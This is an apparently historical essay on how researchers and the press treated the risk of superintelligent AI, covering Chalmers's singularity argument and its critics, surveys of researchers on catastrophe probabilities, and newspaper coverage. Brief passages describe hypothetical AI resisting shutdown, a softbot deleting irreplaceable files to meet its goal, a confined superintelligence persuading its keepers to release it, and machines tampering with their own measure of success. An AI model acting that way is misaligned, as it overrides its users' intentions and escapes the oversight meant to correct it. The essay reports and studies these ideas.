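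The objection that superintelligent AI was far off was about priorities. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), granted that it might exist a century later but denied that this excused anyone from dealing with war, poverty, disease and climate change. McDermott thought environmental catastrophe was a more important topic, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said the same of society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that the second most important topic can still deserve some attention. He argued that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would still leave thousands to work on the internet and millions to work on the environment.

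I. J. Good could have given that answer in 1965, and it has no obvious flaw. A stronger version of the objection is that nobody can make a machine safe without knowing how it will work. Chalmers partly agreed, noting that the Singularity Institute's detailed proposals assumed a particular goal-based design that AI might not follow. The systems that succeeded instead learned their behaviour from examples, and early work on other designs was of limited use for them.

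By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress is hard to reconcile with the claim that powerful AI was centuries away. It does not resolve the objections about uploading, about whether improvements in intelligence lead to further improvements without limit, or about whether a powerful machine would be dangerous.

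The second premise depends on how AI is created. Chalmers argued that engineers can usually extend a working method by improving the program or training it for longer. Human reproduction can't be extended in this way to produce greater intelligence. He admitted that brain emulation has the same problem, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. This is awkward for his argument, since emulation was now his main support for the first premise. He expected emulated brains running on fast hardware to help people find some other method, which is plausible but adds a step. In Awret's summary, McDermott denied that either hardware or software would extend so smoothly, because breakthroughs in design are unpredictable. Chalmers answered that the premise needs only one modest extension beyond the human level.

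**The third premise** contains Good's intelligence explosion. It rests on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design another that is 10 per cent more intelligent, 49 generations produce a hundredfold increase. If the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the total increase never passes about 21 per cent. McDermott expected the gains to shrink in this way, and according to Awret, Aleksander did too. Yudkowsky had raised the same question earlier with his comparison to a nuclear reactor.

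Chalmers thought it would be very surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the highest possible intelligence. He also argued that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in results, giving the example that Turing designed a computer while an average person designs nothing of importance. That example is weak because Turing drew on mathematics and engineering that many others had built up. The economist Robin Hanson argued for tracking what groups achieve rather than the intelligence of any single system.

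At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument in which a "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, who could teach better ones again, causing a "teaching explosion". Few people would expect such an explosion, although the reasoning has the same form. If Good was right, designing machines must differ from teaching people in some relevant way, such as not being limited by a fixed brain size. Chalmers suggested differences of this sort, but neither he nor his critics had measurements. He thought his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it.

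Others doubted that intelligence was a single quantity that could explode. Human mental abilities tend to be correlated, but those of machines might not be, and Dennett added that any scale people devise will be centred on people. Chalmers therefore rebuilt the argument without the word "intelligence". His version needs one ability that improves itself, perhaps programming, and another that people care about, perhaps scientific reasoning, which rises when the first has risen far enough. This answers the general objection, but whether the first ability would raise the second is still a question of fact for each pair. Chalmers granted that the link was more plausible for science than for happiness. A machine could also do great harm if it was good at planning and at breaking into computers, even if it was hopeless at poetry.

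### Would it be dangerous?

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company that made the Palm handheld computer, told *IEEE Spectrum* that there would be "no runaway growth in intelligence", because exponential growth consumes resources exponentially. In the same answer, he said he expected people to build machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps quickly. Omohundro's argument requires only that such machines be built. Hawkins was as firm a critic of the singularity as the magazine found, but he did not dispute the point that mattered most to people worried about AI.

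The roboticist Rodney Brooks did address that point in his essay for the same issue. He expected machines to become more intelligent gradually, over generations, and he doubted that they would decide to take over, because people would put the same technology into their own heads and so "always be a step ahead". The stronger part of his argument is that progress would be gradual, which would give people more chances to notice and correct mistakes. The other part depends on implants keeping pace with the machines, and by 2026 they were far behind.

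The AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers had another reason for not worrying much. In *What about the Singularity?*, he imagined running a human-level machine for 72 hours at a million times human speed. It would live through more than 8,200 years and probably go insane from boredom. Yudkowsky had already complained about this habit of putting oneself in the machine's place. Kuipers conceded that a machine able to amuse itself would end the 72 hours "somewhere unimaginable to us".

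A more respectable hope is that a very intelligent machine would also be good. Chalmers connected this to Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, an intelligence explosion might also bring a "morality explosion". David Hume held that a perfectly rational mind can have any goals. Chalmers leaned towards Hume, which brought him close to Yudkowsky's position. He wrote that if a powerful AI valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. Awret thought most AI researchers also leaned towards Hume. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, so the hope is not foolish, but it requires the machine's morality to protect humans. Awret remarked that a machine might revise its values rationally and still decide to rid the planet of biological life.

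Hanson thought people should worry less about a machine's values and more about whether it obeyed the law. He argued that contracts already keep the peace between older generations and younger, stronger ones. Chalmers doubted that humans would have enough to offer in a contract with machines. In his view, if the machines were much more powerful than humans and had different values, human laws would give them little reason to behave, and their own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

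The bluntest criticism of the case for AI risk came from Ben Goertzel, who belonged to the same transhumanist community as Yudkowsky. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) accepted that AGI carried risks but objected to the institute's stronger belief that building it without special precautions would likely lead to disaster. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for this belief, so he constructed one himself. In his version, most possible minds have values that do not fit "complex, fragile" human ones, and a superhuman AGI would probably be one of those minds. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed but rejected the premises. Two years later, the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky published a longer critique of the institute.

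A claim about most possible minds does seem to be weak evidence about the one that engineers will build, because they do not pick minds at random. Companies later trained their models on large amounts of human writing, which gave the models a lot of information about what people value. This supports Goertzel's position on this point. But it does not answer Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard, that a machine could understand people's wishes and have no reason to carry them out.

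The most common practical objection was that making AI safe would be easier than making it intelligent. *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh 2001), a *Wired* article about Yudkowsky, quoted Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor at a leading AI journal. Halevy was not concerned, because he thought making a system reasonably intelligent was such an enormous challenge that friendliness would be "relatively easy to solve". This was a sensible guess in 2001, since people who understood intelligence well enough to build it might also know how to give it the right goals, and would have a real machine to test them on.

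But understanding might not come first. Chalmers pointed out that learning and artificial evolution could produce an intelligent system whose final values its designers controlled only indirectly. He also discussed Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny", a system that would monitor other AI research and hold it back. He noted that adding a safety requirement makes a machine harder to build, so the most advanced machine at any moment is likely to be one without that requirement. By late 2026 companies had solved much of what Halevy had found daunting, but their methods for aligning and monitoring AI remained imperfect.

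### Safety as ordinary engineering

Two members of Halevy's department had worked on a small piece of the problem seven years before he spoke to *Wired*. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, began with Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They subtitled the paper "a call to arms" and warned that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". The paper appeared at AAAI's annual conference, with funding from the US Navy's research office and the National Science Foundation, so its science-fiction title evidently did not keep the profession from giving it a hearing.

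Their main example was a "softbot", a software robot, told to reduce a computer's disk use to below 90 per cent. It succeeds by deleting files that its owner cannot replace. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it does what it was told and causes harm that nobody told it to avoid.

Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of rule. A "dont-disturb" rule overrides any order and names a condition that the agent must never violate, such as that every file it deletes must have a backup on tape. Under a "restore" rule, the agent only has to tidy up afterwards, such as by recompressing files it has opened, and the order takes priority if the two conflict. Both kinds of rule are applied relative to the state in which the agent found the world, so it need not protect a file that is already unprotected, but it must not leave any others unprotected.

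The softbot assembles a plan from a sequence of actions, checking each one's effects against the rules before adding it. Suppose an action would delete a paper that has no backup. The check finds a violation, and the program has four possible responses. It can ignore the violation if the harmful result was already true at the start, but here the file exists. It can arrange conditions so that the action lacks its harmful effect, but deleting a file always removes it. It can add a step that makes the action harmless, in this case copying the file to tape first. Failing that, it must reject the action and look for another way to free up space. Each check is quick, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the rule.

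The method assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about its world, that nothing else changes that world, and that every action has exactly the predicted result. Someone also has to think of the harms and write them down. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged these limits and said they wanted to illustrate the technical issues, not to offer the right way to build agents. Their method would not have satisfied Yudkowsky, who mainly feared harms that the programmers had failed to foresee. But they had stated a problem that a computer scientist could make progress on, with definitions to criticise and computing requirements to calculate. They made no forecast about superintelligence, so a reader could accept the paper without having any opinion about the singularity.

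The idea of keeping a dangerous AI in a closed environment also had a precedent in ordinary computer security. Chalmers proposed testing early systems inside simulated worlds, but argued that a superintelligence would almost certainly get out, since even watching it lets information through and it could persuade its keepers to release it. In his commentary, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy traced the idea to the "confinement problem" Butler Lampson described in 1973, which was how to stop a program from leaking information.

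The standard AI textbook treated the danger similarly. In the 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig listed six possible harms from AI, from lost jobs to the end of the human race. They gave the sceptics' reason for doubting a singularity, that other technologies have grown quickly and then levelled off. But they also discussed Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Omohundro's chess program, and concluded that even a program meant only for chess needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself. They described friendliness as the design problem of building checks and balances that keep a system's goals acceptable as it changes. The discussion took up a few of the book's more than a thousand pages, but students all over the world used the book. Another textbook of the period, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, was less specific. Its section *Social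 and Ethical Consequences* described autonomous agents as in one sense just the next stage of technology and in another "a profound discontinuity".

By 2014 the risks of general AI had filled an issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. The philosopher Vincent Müller edited it from papers given at a conference in Oxford in December 2012. Omohundro and Goertzel contributed. Miles Brundage argued that giving machines moral principles would not be enough to ensure good results. Yampolskiy examined how a machine might tamper with its own measure of success, whereas Weld and Etzioni had been able to assume that their softbot would not change its rules.

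## What researchers said when asked: surveys and interviews, 2006 to 2013

Anyone who published on AI risk, for or against, had chosen to write about it, so their papers reveal little about the thousands of AI researchers who wrote nothing. The AAAI panel had reported "overall skepticism" but gave no figure. Between 2006 and 2013, several people asked researchers directly what they thought. The results do not fit well with the idea that researchers flatly dismissed the subject, but most come from small groups who already cared about it.

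### Two polls of computer scientists, 1972 and 2006

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, ran a much earlier survey in 1972. Many of the 67 respondents put adult human-level intelligence in machines more than fifty years away. Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. According to his summary, quoted in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and some chose "overwhelming".

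Michie left no record of how many people answered that question or what they took "takeover" to mean. But roughly half of these working scientists declined to call the risk negligible in 1972, when nobody was campaigning about AI risk. So the subject cannot have become marginal simply because nobody in the field had ever found it plausible.

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark fifty years since the summer workshop there that launched the field. All the surviving participants of the 1956 workshop came, along with other prominent researchers and a group of graduate students, and they voted on multiple-choice questions. One question was how soon machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 (41 per cent) chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". Only nine expected it within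 25 years.

The vote may not explain the neglect by itself, although someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible has no reason to study its dangers. The phrase "every other aspect" arguably includes humour, grief and a sense of beauty, and Omohundro's chess robot could resist its owner without any of them. On the same day, the participants also voted on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. Only 15 of 110 voters, or 14 per cent, chose "never". Many of those who had voted "never" on the broader question apparently objected to the word "every" more than to the idea of a thinking machine.

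The results that Müller and Bostrom published from AI@50 cover dates and methods but not whether such machines would be dangerous.

### Polls among the interested

The next few polls did cover danger, but their respondents came from conferences about AGI or its consequences. In March 2009, Ben Goertzel and two co-authors surveyed 21 participants at the AGI conference in Washington, 17 of whom were doing AI research (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel 2010, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*). The three asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI able to pass for a human in conversation came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company.

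Opinions "diverged wildly". Four of the 21 respondents put the chance of a bad outcome above 60 per cent regardless of who built the machine. Most of the others gave estimates that depended on the builder, and several said they worried more about what people would do with AGI than about the AGI itself. That differs from Yudkowsky's fear of losing control of the machine, since people can do harm with an AGI that obeys them perfectly.

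Goertzel and colleagues surveyed attendees at an AGI conference, and the median respondent gave an even chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040. They concluded that the prospect of human-level AI arriving soon was "not a fringe belief". Their sample could hardly support this, since people who doubt that AGI is coming seldom attend AGI conferences. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that collects and runs such surveys, makes the same objection in its *AGI-09 Survey*.

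Two years later Goertzel and the writer James Barrat emailed two questions to attendees of the 2011 AGI conference. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* (2018), about 85 per cent of the 60 respondents thought AGI would be beneficial. This sounds far more optimistic than the 2009 result, but the question was cruder. Someone who expected an 80 per cent chance of a golden age and a 20 per cent chance of extinction could honestly have answered "beneficial".

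In January 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom handed out a paper questionnaire at a conference on machine intelligence run by their own Future of Humanity Institute. They got back 35 forms, a response rate of about 41 per cent. Respondents divided their probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and put most of the weight at the two ends (Sandberg and Bostrom 2011, *Machine Intelligence Survey*). Many individuals gave high probabilities to both extremes, so the conference had not split into optimists and pessimists.

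On average, these 35 people had thought about the subject nearly enough to call it a minor research interest. Twenty-two of them worked in philosophy, computing or AI and robotics, and the rest in fields from physics to literature and business. Their field made no detectable difference to the outcomes they expected, though with so few people only a large difference would have shown up. Sandberg and Bostrom called the poll informal and its respondents self-selected, and advised taking the results with "a large grain of salt".

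### Thirty-seven experts by email

Alexander Kruel, a contributor to LessWrong, wrote to experts who had shown no particular interest in AI risk. In his template, which is still on LessWrong, he told them that he was not a journalist and wanted to estimate "the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI". From 2011 until probably 2012 he interviewed 37 people, including Nils Nilsson and Paul Cohen, both senior figures in American AI, as well as the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman.

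Kruel asked about the probability of human extinction from "badly done AI". Pat Hayes, known for his work on expressing common-sense knowledge in logic, replied: "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* gives an arbitrary selection of the other answers. Brandon Rohrer put the probability below 1 per cent, Tim Finin at one in a thousand and Cohen at "near zero". William Uther thought "'Terminator' style machines run amok" unlikely. J. Storrs Hall could imagine extinction if some military built an AI into a doomsday device. Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them. AI Impacts' overall impression is that most of the 37 found extinction implausible.

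This is the best direct evidence that researchers dismissed the idea, and Hayes's answer of zero is the most dismissive one possible. It is also stronger than it looks, because Kruel had asked how likely extinction was if someone built "badly done" AI, which he defined as AGI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved to be safe. Even a person who thought AGI was a thousand years off could still have given a high number.

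However, Kruel's definition of "badly done" would have seemed odd to a computer scientist, because almost no large program comes with a proof that it is safe. By that standard, nearly all software is badly done. Some of the experts may have pictured an ordinary program with bugs. LessWrong members also argued about the wording. In the edit history of LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*, an editor complained that Kruel had taken no care to avoid questions likely to provoke disdain.

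Twenty of the experts gave full numerical forecasts for when AI would be about as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and their median date for an even chance of this was 2035. That was earlier than the median at Sandberg and Bostrom's conference, where people were far more worried. One of the earliest forecasts came from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who according to TIME gave an even chance by 2028. AGI researchers like Legg probably made the median earlier, but the low estimates of risk can't have come only from a belief that AGI was centuries away.

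Michael Littman, a computer scientist who works on machines that learn by trial and error, gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2062 in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*. He put the chance that badly done AI would cause extinction at "epsilon", a mathematical term for an arbitrarily small number. He also said that whenever he and his colleagues demonstrated learning robots to the public, someone asked whether this was the first step toward Skynet, the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Littman found that the question stopped all useful discussion of the research, and films had made him weary of the subject before Kruel wrote to him. His views had changed little six years later, when the blogger jefftk (2017) reported in *Conversation with Michael Littman* that Littman thought human-level AI probable but very far off, and saw no value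 in work on its long-term risks.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The largest survey of the period began from the complaint that this whole report is about. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom observed that some people worried about superintelligent AI, while in "other quarters" the issues "are ignored or considered science fiction", and they set out to measure how opinion was actually distributed. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent a short online questionnaire to 549 people in four groups:

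- participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised;
- participants in two conferences on AGI and its risks, held together in Oxford in December 2012, one organised and the other hosted by Müller and Bostrom;
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body that admits only published researchers;
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to a Microsoft database.

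Müller and Bostrom expected some readers to object to words such as "singularity", "AGI" and even "artificial intelligence", so they invented a neutral term. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine existing. Then, assuming that one would exist at some point, they divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

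The table gives each group's average probability for the two bad outcomes.

| Group | Asked | Answered | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 13% | 6% | 19% |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 13% | 8% | 21% |
| Everyone | 549 | 170 | 13% | 18% | 31% |

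Müller and Bostrom summarized the experts as putting the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at "about one in three". That figure matches the bottom row, but no group of mainstream AI researchers gave it. The two technical groups put the chance at about one in five, and their probability of an existential catastrophe was a third or less of the AGI group's.

The overall figure depends on how many people from each group replied. The AGI participants made up 20 per cent of those asked and 42 per cent of those who answered, while the Greek researchers made up 46 per cent of those asked and 15 per cent of those who answered. Weighting each group by the number asked lowers the probability of an extremely bad outcome from 18 per cent to about 12, and of a bad or extremely bad outcome from 31 to about 25. This is no more correct than the published average, because there is no reason to think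 that 250 Greek researchers and 111 conference-goers are the right mixture of "experts" either. The figures for the separate groups are much more informative than any combined number.

The AGI enthusiasts and the most-cited authors also differed on other questions. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years of reaching the human level. The median answer was 90 per cent in the AGI group and 50 per cent among the most-cited authors. The most-cited authors gave a median of 5 per cent for this happening within two years, which fits the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. When asked what would contribute most to human-level AI, 46 per cent of the AGI group selected whole brain emulation, the method on which Chalmers had rested much of his argument, but none of the most-cited authors did.

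However, they did not dismiss human-level AI itself. Their median date for an even chance of achieving it was 2050, ten years later than the AGI group's. They also gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8 per cent, which is far from "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous."

A few people with extreme views can produce an average like this. If three of the 29 authors had said 75 per cent and the other 26 had said zero, the mean would still have been about 8 per cent. The actual answers were less lopsided, at least for the two bad outcomes together. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell reported in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that more than half of the group gave those outcomes a combined chance of at least 15 per cent. Müller and Bostrom did not ask what respondents thought would go wrong,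 however. "On balance bad" might mean mass unemployment, and an existential catastrophe might begin with a government misusing a perfectly obedient machine.

### The people who did not reply

Of the 100 most-cited authors, 71 did not answer. Their absence would barely skew the results if they were just busy, but if they ignored the survey because they found its subject silly, those who did answer would take the subject more seriously than the whole group does. This non-response bias is a particular problem here because the survey was supposed to detect contempt for the subject.

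The people who did not reply could have changed the averages considerably. The 29 authors who answered gave an extremely bad outcome 8 per cent on average. If the other 71 had all agreed with Hayes and said zero, the average for the whole hundred would have been 29 × 8 ÷ 100, or about 2.3 per cent. If they had matched the AGI group's 24 per cent, it would have been (29 × 8 + 71 × 24) ÷ 100, or about 19 per cent. Neither case is likely, but the 29 answers do not rule out either. The Greek figure is even less certain, because only 26 of 250 members replied. The same two assumptions give it a range of 0.6 to 22 per cent.

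Müller and Bostrom knew that skeptics might not reply, so their letter to the most-cited authors asked for a response "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But it also named both men and said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Recipients who thought superintelligence was nonsense could see what the questionnaire was for, and may have ignored it.

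At least one person, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, refused to answer for that reason. Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He said that talk of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of AI's failures, and that even writing the questions was a waste of time. He let Müller and Bostrom publish his reply.

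To find out whether other non-respondents felt the same, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the group of most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. Two of the three were from the most-cited group, and they expected human-level AI sooner than that group's average. Müller and Bostrom reported that they had found no support for the concern that non-respondents expected it later.

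They admitted that the sample was too small for a confident judgement, and it was probably too small for any. Twenty-five of the 28 still did not answer, and the three who did were the most willing to be persuaded. Someone who shared Dreyfus's opinion would be among the last to agree to answer. The comparison covered only the dates, so it does not show whether non-respondents thought AI would be dangerous.

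Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who has run four large surveys of AI researchers, discussed how common refusals like his are in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. A tiny informal poll had suggested that perhaps 10 per cent of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, and she thought even that was probably too high. If about seven of the 71 non-respondents among the most-cited authors had stayed away for this reason and would have said zero, and the rest would have answered like those who replied, the average would fall only from 8 per cent to about 7.4. But Grace's invitations are deliberately vague, mentioning only "the future of AI progress". An invitation to contribute to a book about the dangers of superintelligence may well have put off more people.

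More than half of the 29 researchers who replied gave a bad or extremely bad outcome a 15 per cent chance or more. So at least 15 of the 100 most-cited researchers in AI held this view, whatever the 71 who did not reply believed. Fifteen is a minority, but it is many times the number of prominent AI researchers who had said anything of the kind in print.

### Later surveys

All the studies in this part date from after 2014, when the subject's standing had begun to change, so they can't show directly what researchers thought in 2010. But they are much larger than the earlier ones, and they help separate researchers' real opinions from the effects of how questions were worded.

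In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had AAAI survey 193 of its fellows, researchers with long and distinguished records. The only question was when superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. Etzioni treated 25 years as the limit of the foreseeable future and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

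Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was one of the most worried people in the field. They said that by the same reasoning nobody need worry about climate change. Their criticism is correct, and it applies equally to anyone who uses the AI@50 vote as proof that researchers had considered AI risk and rejected it. The comments that came with Etzioni's poll are perhaps better evidence of attitudes than the numbers. One respondent, quoted by BioEdge, called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump. Etzioni later apologised for printing the comparison.

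In the same year Grace and several colleagues surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) charts what 355 of them expected the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at everything to be. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the same median from a 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents. The mean in that survey was 9 per cent, and 38 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

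The mean is close to the 8 per cent that 29 people had given Müller and Bostrom ten years earlier. The match may be partly coincidence, because the definitions and populations differ, but it makes it less likely that the older figure came mainly from a few eccentrics.

Only about 15 per cent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part, so non-response could have distorted this result too. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had read the questions and declined, much as Dreyfus had. He thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, did not answer either, but her reason was that she generally ignores emails from strangers who want her to do more work.

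Unlike Müller and Bostrom, Grace could test whether people worried about AI risk had skewed the results by replying in large numbers. She had asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3 per cent called it a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similar was 5 per cent, the same as for all respondents, so the worried group can't have produced that median. The test can't detect bias caused by people who had scarcely thought about the subject and threw the email away because it sounded foolish.

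Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the replies by hand. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that about 3 per cent named existential risk and another 4 per cent the alignment or control of AI. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation all came up more often. These results look very different from Grace's but are compatible with them, because a researcher can put extinction at 5 per cent when asked for a number and still name misinformation when asked an open question.

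For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in May and June 2026, producing the newest figures. The experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. The panel and the question both differ from the earlier ones, but after thirteen years of major progress in AI the estimates are still roughly the same size.

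### How a field can expect possible disaster and not work on it

If the most-cited authors really thought there was an 8 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, it is puzzling that almost none of them worked on the problem. Engineers would not ignore an 8 per cent chance that a bridge would collapse.

Part of the answer is that the 8 per cent figure had no date attached and assumed that human-level AI would eventually exist. The most-cited authors' median forecast was only a 10 per cent chance of it arriving by 2024. Multiplying the two figures gives a chance of about 0.8 per cent that human-level AI would be built by then and lead to catastrophe. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with a mean and assumes that an early machine would be no more dangerous than a late one. A researcher in 2013 planning the next decade's work could reasonably have thought something else was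 more urgent.

That explains why any one person stayed away better than it explains why nearly everyone did, because Chalmers argued that even a 1 per cent chance would justify having at least a hundred people work on the subject.

Many of the numbers were probably not settled beliefs, either. Someone who has never considered a question and has to pick a figure for "extremely bad" may choose 5 per cent because zero seems arrogant. Grace found that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. That is reassuring about bias, but it also suggests that people can give such a figure easily and that it may have little effect on what they do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, in which 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 63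 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term now refers to Omohundro's point that machines with very different goals would all have reason to resist being switched off. If most experts did not know this argument in 2025, few researchers in 2010 can have studied and rejected it.

Some people had thought carefully about the risk, gave catastrophe a high probability, and kept working on AI anyway. Müller and Bostrom's AGI group put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24 per cent, the highest of the four groups, and most of its members did technical work aimed at building AGI. They also gave an "extremely good" outcome a 28 per cent chance. McAllester had expressed a similar mix of hope and alarm. These people were willing to risk disaster for the chance of a good outcome. The most-cited authors had even less reason to stop, since they put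 the chance of a good or extremely good outcome at 60 per cent.

The most direct evidence comes from surveys that Grace and colleagues ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They summarised Russell's version of the alignment problem, in which a very capable machine follows its instructions to the letter even where its users meant something else, and asked how important the problem was, how hard it was, and how valuable it was to work on now. In 2023, 54 per cent of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. Respondents in 2016 had rated it less important, less urgent and less difficult, when the subject was already far more respectable than at the time of the AAAI panel.

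## What the press and the public made of it

Some leading AI researchers thought the public was frightened of AI. The AAAI panel had traced the worry mainly to lay people and science fiction, and wanted to reassure the public. In their 2011 paper *Just an Artifact*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and her co-author Kime similarly complained that a "surprising proportion of our society" had exaggerated fears or hopes for AI, and gave "robot world conquest" as an example of the fears. Newspaper archives and opinion polls offer a rough check on whether these researchers were right.

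### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

The best study of the press is *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017), by Ethan Fast, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Eric Horvitz, who had convened the AAAI panel. They collected every article that *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million in all, and kept the just over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". For each paragraph, three people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated how closely it related to AI and how optimistic it was, and ticked from a list any hopes and concerns it expressed. One of the concerns was "loss of control", which Fast and Horvitz illustrated with Skynet and the film *Ex Machina*.

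Fast and Horvitz counted an article as expressing a concern if any reader had ticked that concern for any of its paragraphs. They then calculated what percentage of each year's AI articles expressed it.

"Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence" (2017), a study of thirty years of New York Times articles, found that coverage of AI shrank after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. AI's association with science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s, well before anyone had founded an institute to study AI risk.

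The tripling rests on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, which is fewer than eight a year and less than 3 per cent of the paragraphs that the hired readers saw. With so few mentions, a handful of articles can change a year's percentage a lot. The figures also run to 2016, so they include the celebrity warnings of 2014, and some of the increase probably came after the period when the subject was marginal. Articles with more paragraphs about AI also had more chances to count, so the share would rise if reporters simply began to write about AI at greater length.

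Counting every paragraph that at least one reader had ticked also meant including some by mistake. Fast and Horvitz measured this for a different concern, military uses of AI, by checking all the ticked paragraphs themselves. About 81 per cent did express the concern. Requiring two ticks removed all the mistakes but lost 41 per cent of the genuine paragraphs, and requiring three lost 82 per cent, so they settled for one. At the same error rate, about 44 of the 231 mentions of loss of control would be mistakes. The true rate may be higher, since military uses are easier to recognise than loss of control. Nobody checked the paragraphs without any ticks, so the number of mentions that all three readers missed is unknown.

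These mistakes probably don't explain the increase. If readers ticked the box wrongly at a steady rate, they added about the same amount to every year's percentage, which would make the growth look smaller than it was. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the readers' answers, ran it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on Reddit, a large discussion site, and found a similar trend. Newspaper editors had no part in choosing these posts, though Reddit's users were hardly typical of the public.

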